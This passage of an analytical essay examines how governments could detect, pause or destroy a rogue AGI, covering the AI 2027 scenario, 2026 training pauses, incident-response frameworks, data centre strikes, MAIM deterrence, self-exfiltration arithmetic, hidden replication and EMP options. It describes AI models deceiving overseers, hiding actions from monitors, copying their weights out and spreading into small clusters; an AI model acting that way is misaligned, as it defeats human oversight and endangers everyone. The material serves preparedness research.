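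The worried researchers tell the committee that the whole project now depends on Agent-4 and that continuing to trust it could lead to a takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. They add that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military force, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring it more closely while work continues at almost full speed.

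The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to it, which helps make the world rich and becomes widely popular. Even suspicious people often relax after long conversations with it. In 2030, an AI that the successor designed with its Chinese counterpart kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

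In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain first blocks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate. Researchers then question isolated copies about their past work, and the copies contradict each other because they can no longer agree on a story. This gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain replaces it with a less capable model that is still misaligned, but whose reasoning people can read.

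If two members of the committee changed their votes, the first result would become the second. Neither ending contains a battle in which people defeat Agent-4. In one, people don't realise they have an enemy until it kills them. In the other, the company can still switch the model off, so no military force is needed. Even then the danger is not over, because a few of the project's leaders start to fantasise about using its AI to take over the world.

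The officials in the story had prepared for a rogue AI by agreeing with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system for data centres where anything suspicious appeared. The intelligence agencies worried most that an AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign enemy in return for protection. When the suspicious system turned out to be the one their own project depended on, the officials held a vote. Agent-4's copies did a year's worth of work every week, so each month of discussion would give it about four more years to prepare.

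*AI 2027* is fiction, so it can't be used to estimate how likely either vote is. Its second ending may also make stopping Agent-4 look too easy, because Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and staff would have to prepare the block on its shared memory without it finding out. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later work by the same group, explores what might happen if Agent-4 did not "go down without a fight". In that version, OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it, which would make a pause even less attractive to the company.

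The US vice-president, JD Vance, has read *AI 2027*. The columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race. The LessWrong post *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes him as answering, "I don't know. That's a good question." The post also argues that most readers have taken the scenario as a warning about competition with China. Leaders who read it that way might decide to develop AI faster.

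### Pauses and agreements in 2026

AI companies made some real decisions in 2026 that can be compared with the imagined ones. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* Anthropic described pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The company fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

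AI companies are therefore willing to stop valuable work for a few weeks, even without proof that a model has hostile goals. This counts against the most pessimistic view, that competition makes any pause impossible. But each company was dealing with models on its own machines and could decide for itself when to resume. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

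A stop of many months would be harder for one company to bear, because its rivals might not stop too. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included senior executives, so some of the people best placed to know apparently thought that the tools were missing.

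There are also reasons to doubt how strongly the companies want to be slowed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) notes that their business has become enormously lucrative during the years they have warned about AI. It also quotes a New York politician's charge that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. The AI Futures Project proposed something much more demanding in July. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making AI laboratories more open about their work.

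President Trump has been reluctant to slow AI development. In September he did not want to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He has signed an executive order on AI with a 30-day review period, which the policy analyst Dave Kasten calls a "reasonable compromise" in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Kasten is more concerned about models that companies use internally. He says Anthropic had been using its model Mythos for about a month before the US government knew about it, and a government cannot order a company to stop a system it doesn't know about.

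Trump did agree with China's president, Xi Jinping, to set up a way for their countries to warn each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' announcements. The White House describes a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese version refers to "AI incidents". The two countries also created a dialogue about risks and benefits, which will meet next no later than November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

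Players in all four runs of RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China, so this is a real improvement. A back channel could save days if an AGI spread from one country to the other. On 10 November, however, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. He also expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release. The two governments have promised to talk, but promising to shut down a data centre at the other's request would be much harder, and each would also have to believe the other's warnings.

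### Who would decide, and with what powers

A government could avoid part of the argument during a crisis by settling in advance who decides, what evidence they need and what they may order. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks did not agree on one. The study recommends that developers write down how a warning should move up the organisation, practise the procedure and protect whistleblowers. It also asks governments to consider making companies report incidents.

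The most detailed proposal for what governments could order comes from Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He separates adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately resists people, from accidental ones, in which for example many systems interact too fast for people to supervise them. He then sorts both kinds into three classes of severity:

| Class | If an AI is resisting people | If the cause is an accident |
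|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, use of other AI against it | Automatic off-switches, isolated test environments, points where a person must approve the next step |
| 1 | Shutdown of networks, denial of compute, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production, even at the price of catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across many countries at once |

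Gruetzemacher thinks accidents call for automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too fast. Companies and regulators could install many of these now with fairly little political difficulty. Against a hostile AI, he prefers deliberate steps that leaders authorise one at a time, because the AI will adapt to each one. Those steps would need legal authority at the level of national security.

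It is hard to know which column of the table applies. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, but the choice between an automatic response and a deliberate one depends on them. An AGI could disguise an attack as an accident. It could also trip the circuit-breakers repeatedly until people grew tired of the disruption and turned them off. Deliberate steps are harder to exploit this way, but Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents may move faster than people can decide.

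According to Gruetzemacher's review of earlier work, Boudreaux and colleagues argue in another 2025 RAND paper that planning is urgent, and they outline the institutions it would require. Stix and colleagues want emergency plans that are wide-reaching and easy to put into effect. They also suggest reducing the number of hard decisions by giving each AI system only the permissions its task requires. An accounting system that can't send money or start other programs is less dangerous while officials argue about it. But companies will want to give more capable systems more to do, and Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to grow.

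Some parts of a response plan exist. California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that advanced AI developers should identify, respond to and report. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should assess and reduce the risk. China has gone further in its general emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. These measures help a government hear about a problem or recognise it as an emergency, but they are less useful for deciding whose computers to switch off.

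A president might have to stretch laws written for other purposes. In the slower ending of *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five companies' AGI projects and transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The act lets the US government direct private industry for national defence. This works in the story because the companies' leaders get jobs in the combined project and agree not to sue. A company that believed its AI was harmless might go to court instead, and even a short case could give the AGI the time it needed.

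No government has authority over copies of the AGI in other countries. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency. The British think tank Chatham House suggests that existing organisations prepare procedures they can use without waiting for a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Such procedures would speed up communication, but a government that refused to switch off its own data centres could probably ignore them.

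Experts don't expect law and policy to solve the problem quickly. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), 24 American specialists judged 11 kinds of measure over three rounds of questions and were not very optimistic about them. They answered in January and February 2025, before the incidents that led companies to pause their training, so their views may have changed.

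Governments can make a shutdown easier to order by making it less harmful. If hospitals had paper records and spare generators, and food suppliers could work without the internet, leaders would have less to fear from a mistaken order. Gruetzemacher argues that they would then be more likely to give the order when it was needed. In the calculation above, backup systems that cut the cost of a national shutdown from $2 trillion to $500 billion would lower the suspicion needed to justify it from 4 per cent to 1 per cent.

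This kind of preparation also avoids the argument about slowing AI down. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its AI industry against shocks and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without restricting the pace of progress. The paper is mainly about conflict between states, but a president who refuses to slow development could prepare for an AGI in the same way, by paying for generators and backup systems.

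## Destroying an AGI that still runs in known data centres

If leaders decide to fight, they will have their best chance against an AGI whose copies all run in a few data centres that people can find. It depends on buildings it cannot move, and people own those buildings, supply their electricity and repair the equipment.

To defeat the AGI, people would have to cut off only one essential supply that it could not replace. If it needed five such supplies, and people had an independent 60 per cent chance of cutting off each, they would have a 99 per cent chance of cutting off at least one. The arithmetic of the five conditions for victory favours people here. The chances would not be fully independent, since an AGI that controlled a site's gates and guards could protect everything inside at once. But much of what a site needs arrives from outside, through power lines and pipelines that would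 be very hard to guard.

### What a data centre needs

A loss of cooling would stop an AGI fastest, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Suppose a rack (a cabinet of servers) draws 120 kilowatts and holds 100 litres of cooling water. If the pumps stopped, the water would warm by about 0.3°C per second, or 30°C in under two minutes. The chips would then switch themselves off to avoid damage. Large sites have spare pumps, so people would probably need to get inside or cut the power to every pump. Turning off the mains water would work more slowly, since many sites reuse the same water.

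A loss of grid power would stop some sites at once and others after a day or two. Data centres typically have batteries that last a few minutes while diesel generators start, and they often store enough fuel for a day or more. Refuelling the largest sites would be very hard, because a site drawing 1,000 megawatts from diesel generators would burn about six million litres a day, or 200 tanker lorries' worth, and nobody could deliver that in secret. Some AI sites generate their own electricity from natural gas. To stop those, people would also have to close the gas pipeline.

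The AGI could make its fuel last longer by running fewer chips. A two-day supply would last up to 200 days at 1 per cent of full power, though pumps and other equipment would shorten this. One per cent of the largest site's computing power equals nearly 15,000 high-end AI chips, which could still run many copies of the AGI. A power cut would weaken the AGI quickly, but people might have to block fuel deliveries or enter the site to stop it.

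Withdrawing technicians and spare parts would probably be too slow. From 2018, Microsoft kept a sealed data centre on the seabed off Orkney for about two years, and most of its servers still worked when engineers raised it. If 10 per cent of an AGI's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would still have half of them after six and a half years. A broken pump or transformer could stop a whole hall sooner, but people could not count on one breaking in the first month.

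Cutting off new chips would limit the AGI's growth but wouldn't stop the copies it already had. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. The world's AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. Without new chips, an AGI could still improve its software or take over existing hardware.

### How few sites there are

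Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and other records. Its database from November 2026 covers 99 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. With cooling and other overheads, the sites can draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. The five largest sites are all in the United States and account for 28 per cent of the 15.7 gigawatts. The last column of the table gives computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

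| Site | Owner | Power capacity | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

A list of targets would need frequent updates. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed Colossus 2 at about 946 MW, the same as in September, and ranked it second. Epoch expects about 80 per cent of these estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

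Most of the hardware is also within reach of one government. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch AI also calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so an American president who wanted most of it switched off could start by contacting those five.

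Large AI data centres are hard to hide, which is a strong argument for being able to defeat an AGI at the start of a crisis. Each gives off as much heat as all the appliances in a city, and Epoch AI can sometimes estimate its power from the cooling equipment visible from above. The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a 170 MW site in Inner Mongolia and identifies the chips it probably uses. An intelligence agency with spies and better satellites can probably do more than a private research group.

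But the list leaves out a lot. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites in September, with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute. Only three of the sites were Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Epoch also estimates that smugglers may have brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Companies that bought smuggled chips have a reason to hide them from the officials who would be looking for the AGI.

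Governments could find more of the missing chips if they prepared before a crisis. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that an American and Chinese coalition track chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They want the coalition to prevent superintelligence, but its register of chips would also help anyone trying to shut down an AGI. An AGI that read the register, however, would learn where to look for hardware.

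### From the off-switch to an air strike

People could stop an AGI at a known site in several ways. The times below are rough estimates for a site whose owner and government already have a plan.

| Response | Who can do it | How fast | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown by the operator | The company that runs the model or owns the site | Minutes to hours | Control software that the AGI has taken over, or copies that staff overlook |
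| Cutting grid power | The electricity company or grid operator | Minutes after an order | Batteries, generators and on-site power plants |
| Seizing the site | The host country's police or army | Hours to a day | An unwilling host government, or armed machines and guards |
| Military strike | A state with missiles, drones or bombers | Hours to days | Air defences, bunkers, or fear of retaliation |

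The operator's shutdown is the best of these if it works, because it does the least damage. Staff can act within an hour, as AISI's did in July, but they can also overlook a version of the model that is still running, as OpenAI's did. An AGI might also falsify what staff see on their screens. Disconnecting the outside network and then opening the circuit breakers by hand would be safer, since an AGI that noticed a shutdown might try to send its weights elsewhere before it finished. Developers often rent their computers, so the company that spots the danger may not own the breakers. Amazon, for example, owns the New Carlisle site that Anthropic uses.

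An electricity company could disconnect a site without the operator's consent, though it would probably want a government order first. Disconnecting the site might also cut off homes or hospitals on the same line. The sudden loss of a gigawatt of demand can disturb a power grid, so engineers would want some warning before disconnecting several large sites at once.

Seizing a site takes longer but gives people more control. Soldiers could guard the building while technicians switched off the AI servers and left others running, such as those holding a hospital's records. Investigators could then examine the logs to find out whether the AGI had sent anything out, which would be much harder after a fire. The United States could seize most of the world's AI compute this way. A government worried about an AGI in another country would have to persuade that country to act, or attack it.

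A military strike therefore makes most sense against a foreign site whose government refuses to help, or a site that the AGI itself defends. Missiles can destroy a data centre even if it has its own power station and nobody inside cooperates. But a nuclear-armed host country might treat the strike as the start of a war. If the data centre were under a mountain, ordinary missiles might only cut its cables and vents, though that could be enough to stop the AGI for a while.

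People would have to hit all the AGI's sites at nearly the same time. Suppose each attempt to shut down a site has an independent 95 per cent chance of working in the first hour. If people know the AGI runs at three particular sites, they have an 86 per cent chance of shutting down all three. If they don't know which sites it uses and have to shut down all 99 in Epoch's database, their chance of complete success falls to 0.6 per cent, and on average about five sites would still be running.

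The harm to other users depends on what else the data centre runs. A large site built for AI may do little else, so closing it would mostly hurt its owner and the people who rely on the AI. An ordinary cloud data centre might hold an AGI alongside bank accounts and medical records. Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres show how customers cope when such a site suddenly goes out of service.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres

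On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which rents computers to other organisations. A strike near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, damaged it too. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, for the claim that this was the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider.

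The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and firefighting caused water damage, according to an AWS statement quoted in Fortune (2026). Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that fire crews at one site cut both the mains power and the generators. Backup power may therefore not keep a data centre running if a strike starts a fire.

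The drones seem to have hit only a small amount of computing equipment. At the worst-hit building in Dubai, 14 racks were out of action and another five were affected, according to an internal AWS damage report described by Business Insider and relayed in Centrum.cz's Czech news article *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*. A large data centre can have thousands. Water and damage to the building and its cooling apparently did much more harm than the explosion did to the servers.

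AWS groups its data centres into zones, far enough apart that a fire or power failure in one should not affect the others. But the three zones in the Emirates were close enough together for one country to attack several on the same day, and the strikes took two of them offline.

Repairs took far longer than the attack. Drones disrupted the Bahrain sites again in late March, and there was another fire in early April. At the end of April, Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon expected to need several more months to restore normal service in the Emirates. In September the company still could not restore Bahrain or parts of the Emirates. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes permanent losses of customer data in both countries. *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) found that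 service had still not returned nearly eight months after the first strikes. Amazon did not plan its next update on Bahrain until early 2027.

Much of the work moved elsewhere quickly. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, switched to another AWS region overnight and announced the next day that its services were back, according to Centrum.cz. The news publisher EnterpriseAM moved its website and manually restored missing data from local copies. GDN Online's *Amazon cloud unit's data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes* reports that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and other platforms went down during the disruption, although the bank did not directly blame AWS. Amazon said "a large number" of affected customers were running their applications from other parts of the world, but did not say what share of the work that was.

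If an AGI's only copies had been in those buildings, the strikes might well have stopped it for months. A few drones did the damage, without having to destroy every server. The continuing war slowed the repairs, and 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes Amazon as saying that it needed to assess the site carefully to keep its operators safe. An AGI might care less about its helpers' safety, but it would still need electricians willing to work in a place that people might bomb again.

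The strikes were much less effective at stopping the computers' work. Careem moved to new hardware in one night, while Amazon spent months working on the old hardware. An AGI could try to move its weights in the same way. Amazon also said in April that some work in the Emirates was still running normally. People trying to defeat an AGI would have to treat a region still running at a fraction of its capacity as a failure, even though a bank could accept it as a partial recovery.

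The customers' quick recovery suggests that closing one data centre may harm the public less than officials fear. But they recovered because AWS had working computers in other countries. If governments shut down every large data centre in case the AGI was running there, banks and hospitals would have nowhere to move their systems.

Owners may also make their data centres harder to destroy in the next strike. The Emirates is considering spreading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus across the country, EnterpriseAM reports, citing Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that the Emirates may also put data centres underground. These would be reasonable precautions against Iran, but they would also help an AGI survive an attack by people.

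### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, want states to use the vulnerability of data centres to deter each other. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They model it on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

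MAIM starts from the fear that one country's AI project could endanger all the others. The country could lose control of its AI, which might then threaten everyone, or it could keep control of a superintelligence and use it against its rivals. Either risk gives rivals a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They could secretly interfere with the training of a model, launch cyberattacks on the data centre, or bomb it. A government that expects sabotage should see less point in racing for dominance.

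Sabotage could deter a country even if it only caused delays. Suppose a project needs three years of uninterrupted work, and a rival can attack it once a year and set it back eight months each time. The project would then make four months of progress a year and take nine years. Its leaders might prefer a deal that restrained both sides. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy, so MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

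Like the plan to bomb an AGI, MAIM depends on people being able to find and cripple a large AI project. But it is directed at rival states, so it would not help much if the dangerous system were in the saboteur's own country.

Rivals can see a data centre but not how close its owner is to superintelligence. A large site can run many jobs at once, and its size does not reveal which of them is a training run. A new algorithm could make a project far more dangerous without any change visible by satellite. AI progress also has no moment as clear as a nuclear missile launch at which a rival should act, so a rival might attack too early or wait until it was too late.

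Carrying out the threat would also be dangerous. Iran hit American companies' buildings in the Gulf, but bombing a site in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power's own territory. The threatened country might not believe its rival would dare. Covert hacking carries less risk of war, but the damage is easier to repair and may be hard to tell from an accident. If the victim never realises that the setback was meant as a threat, it has no reason to slow down.

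To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states tell each other clearly how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres. These measures would reduce the risk of mistakes and of civilian deaths. The first two would also help people fight an AGI, because officials would already have thought about strikes and would have fewer people nearby to evacuate.

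Fear of sabotage could instead lead countries to make data centres harder to destroy. They might build them underground, give them their own power stations and surround them with air defences. If the AI inside then turned out to be unaligned, the measures meant to stop foreign attacks would protect it too. Its own government could still enter the site, at least until the AGI controlled the locks.

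### How people could lose this advantage

If robots could maintain the hardware, people would gradually lose the less violent ways to stop an AGI. Much of a technician's work is finding and replacing faulty servers and checking pumps, and owners could redesign the buildings to make this easier for robots. An AGI with such robots and a stock of spare parts could run for years after the human staff left. If its machines also operated a power station and guarded the site, cutting grid power would no longer stop it, and seizing the building could require a battle.

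Maintaining a data centre is much easier than replacing the industry that supplies it. To last without people, an AGI would eventually need robots to mine materials, make chips and build more robots. Until it had them, people could wear it down with a blockade, unless it used that time to build what it lacked. Even a self-sufficient site would be vulnerable to missiles.

Copies elsewhere would remove the advantage sooner. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 92,000 such clusters, so people might have to look for a very small target. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute is probably not in use by the leading AI companies, so a copy would have plenty of other hardware to run on. Once a copy had escaped to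 an unmonitored cluster, bombing the largest data centres might only destroy the computers that people needed to find it.

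## Fighting an AGI that has copied itself across the world

An AGI could send a copy of itself to another country before most missiles could reach its data centre. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1.05 terabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, the transfer time is:

1.05 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 840 seconds = 14 minutes

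A cruise missile flying at 800 km/h takes 75 minutes to cover 1,000 km. In that time the AGI could send five copies of itself, one after another. If each copy started sending as soon as it arrived, there would be 32 copies after 70 minutes, counting the original.

These hardware figures are realistic. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of fast memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, which is enough to hold the weights and leave about 78 gigabytes for the model's working data. Connections of 10 gigabits per second are ordinary in data centres. A ballistic missile would cover 1,000 km in roughly ten minutes, so the AGI would not always copy itself in time, but leaders would probably spend much longer than that deciding whether to launch one.

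### What the copying calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that the AGI faces no obstacles. In practice, the AGI would need permission to read its own weights, a way to send them out of the developer's network, and access to a suitable server elsewhere. Developers already protect their weights against theft, and the same security measures would slow down a model trying to copy itself out.

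The largest models are also harder to move. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size would need five of these servers and take 67 minutes to transfer over the same connection.

Somebody might notice the transfer. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive hacking, who thinks that sending even 100 gigabytes across a company's network for each new copy would be extremely conspicuous. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* make a similar point. This is a good objection if the AGI is breaking into an ordinary company, but a weaker one if it is spreading through its own developer's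 systems, where moving weights between servers is routine. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out.

An AGI on a single server could also do very little work. To run 100,000 copies with a server each, it would need 800,000 chips, with more than half the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's database. A server can run several copies if each works more slowly, but the chips still limit the total work. An AGI that fled to a few hidden servers would therefore lose most of the advantage in numbers that Karnofsky describes.

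AI systems are getting better at copying themselves, although researchers have mostly tested this in simplified conditions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and that there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. In October 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.2, an openly available model, could complete the whole process in a simplified test, according to Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic expects models small enough for household devices to be able to do the same by the end of the year.

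Sceptics doubt that these tests show much about the real world. Nolan quotes the software executive Gregory Kurtzer, who objects that Anthropic's researchers told the models to spread and left the target machines without passwords. The tests are therefore better evidence of what models can do once they have access than of how easily they could get it.

Household devices would be poorly suited to running an AGI in any case. Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters by splitting it across 15 television boxes, but it ran slowly. At the same ratio, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters would need about 600 boxes, which would have to pass data to each other for every word the model produced. An AGI might store its weights this way, but it would still run better on proper servers.

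### Why small groups of copies are hard to root out

In 2024 Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR wrote in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* that copies of a rogue AI could earn money, buy or rent chips, and spread over many small hidden clusters, which the authorities would struggle to shut down.

Small clusters don't stand out physically. A server with eight H200 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, similar to a home charger for an electric car. Satellites can spot a site that uses as much power as a city, but not two servers in the back room of an office.

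Another reason is that finding one cluster of copies may not lead investigators to the rest. Spies have long organised themselves in cells whose members know few people outside the cell, so that one arrest does limited damage. An AGI could arrange its copies this way. If it had 200 clusters, and the authorities had an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each within a year, they would miss ten on average and have about a one in 28,500 chance of finding all 200.

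The surviving groups could also set up new ones while the search went on. If the number of groups grows by a factor *g* each month, and the authorities remove a share *f* of them, the number falls only if

*g* × (1 − *f*) < 1

For groups that double every four months, *g* is about 1.19, so the authorities have to remove at least 16 per cent a month to stop the number from growing. If they removed 30 per cent a month, they would still need about two and a half years to get from 200 groups down to one.

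However, an AGI would leave more traces as it grew, so people might be able to keep it small even if they could not get rid of it. That would not be enough if a superintelligence could still win with very few resources. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with titotal about whether it could.

Gruetzemacher sorts hostile AI systems by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in the world's infrastructure:

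| | Not yet embedded | Deeply embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is fairly easy to contain | A swarm of simple agents on cloud servers and household devices |
| More capable | A recent escapee that still depends on computers people can identify | A system that has prepared for countermeasures and may control money or machinery |

Early detection matters most just after an AGI escapes. A capable AGI may then be able to run in only one or two places, so people could still stop it by disconnecting a few machines. Gruetzemacher expects this period to be short. Copying the weights might take only 14 minutes, but renting servers under several names, finding helpers and building up savings would probably take days or weeks. A search as quick as OpenAI's after the Hugging Face attack might be fast enough, but OpenAI began that search only after the attack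 was over.

### Could one country attack it everywhere at once?

If people missed that chance, a government might look for a weapon that would work even if no one knew where the copies were. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Vox that in discussions of rogue AI, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three of them: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the internet, and AI tools designed to fight the rogue AI.

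He chose these options because they might reach the whole world and because the United States could perhaps carry them out quickly and alone. He assumed that the AI had spread around the world, or soon would, and that leaders already knew it posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. In that situation, leaders might accept damage they would never consider in any other crisis.

### Electromagnetic pulse

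A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth can damage electronics on the ground even though its blast never reaches them. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons off air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, making them emit a brief, very strong burst of radio waves. Wires on the ground pick up the burst like antennas, and the resulting surge can burn out whatever they connect to. A slower pulse follows, which mainly threatens long power lines and the equipment attached to them.

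Vermeer concentrates on the first burst because it is the part most likely to destroy computers. Its peak strength is about 50,000 volts per metre, which would produce 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long and could ruin small components. A larger bomb would not help much, since the peak hardly rises once a weapon is above a certain size.

Ordinary buildings offer a lot of protection. Windowless metal walls would cut the field to a tenth of its strength, so the same short wire would pick up only 50 volts. Concrete and brick help less, but still noticeably. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer suspects the construction of large data centres may shield them particularly well. The pulse might therefore leave an AGI's servers working but wreck the power lines that supply them and everybody else.

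Each detonation would also cover a fairly small area. A pulse can reach more than a million square kilometres, but it would exceed three quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000, an area slightly larger than Portugal. The world has about 150 million square kilometres of land. To cover a tenth of it strongly, the calculation is:

150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² per detonation = 150 detonations

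Vermeer offers this as an extreme example, and fewer weapons would do if a weaker pulse were enough. But the attacker could not detonate them all at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each detonation. An AGI with helpers or robots could use that time to unplug some of its machines. A tenth of the land might hold most of the world's large data centres, but an AGI that expected such an attack would keep copies elsewhere.

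For the attack to be worthwhile, four assumptions would have to hold:

1. The pulse damages enough of the equipment on which the AGI depends.
2. The attacker has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them to the right places.
3. The attack does more harm to the AGI than to people's ability to survive and keep fighting.
4. Other nuclear powers do not respond with their own weapons.

Nobody can check the first assumption without setting off a real pulse, because the damage depends on the position, wiring and shielding of millions of different devices. The second is more plausible for the United States, which has several thousand warheads, but it may not have enough with the right design and delivery system. Vermeer thinks the United States could probably cover a limited set of targets, such as one country's data centres.

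The third assumption is doubtful because people depend on electronics too. A pulse strong enough to cripple an AGI would probably also stop water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries in the same area, along with the telephones and computers people would need to keep fighting. An AGI with shielded robots and spare copies might recover before people did.

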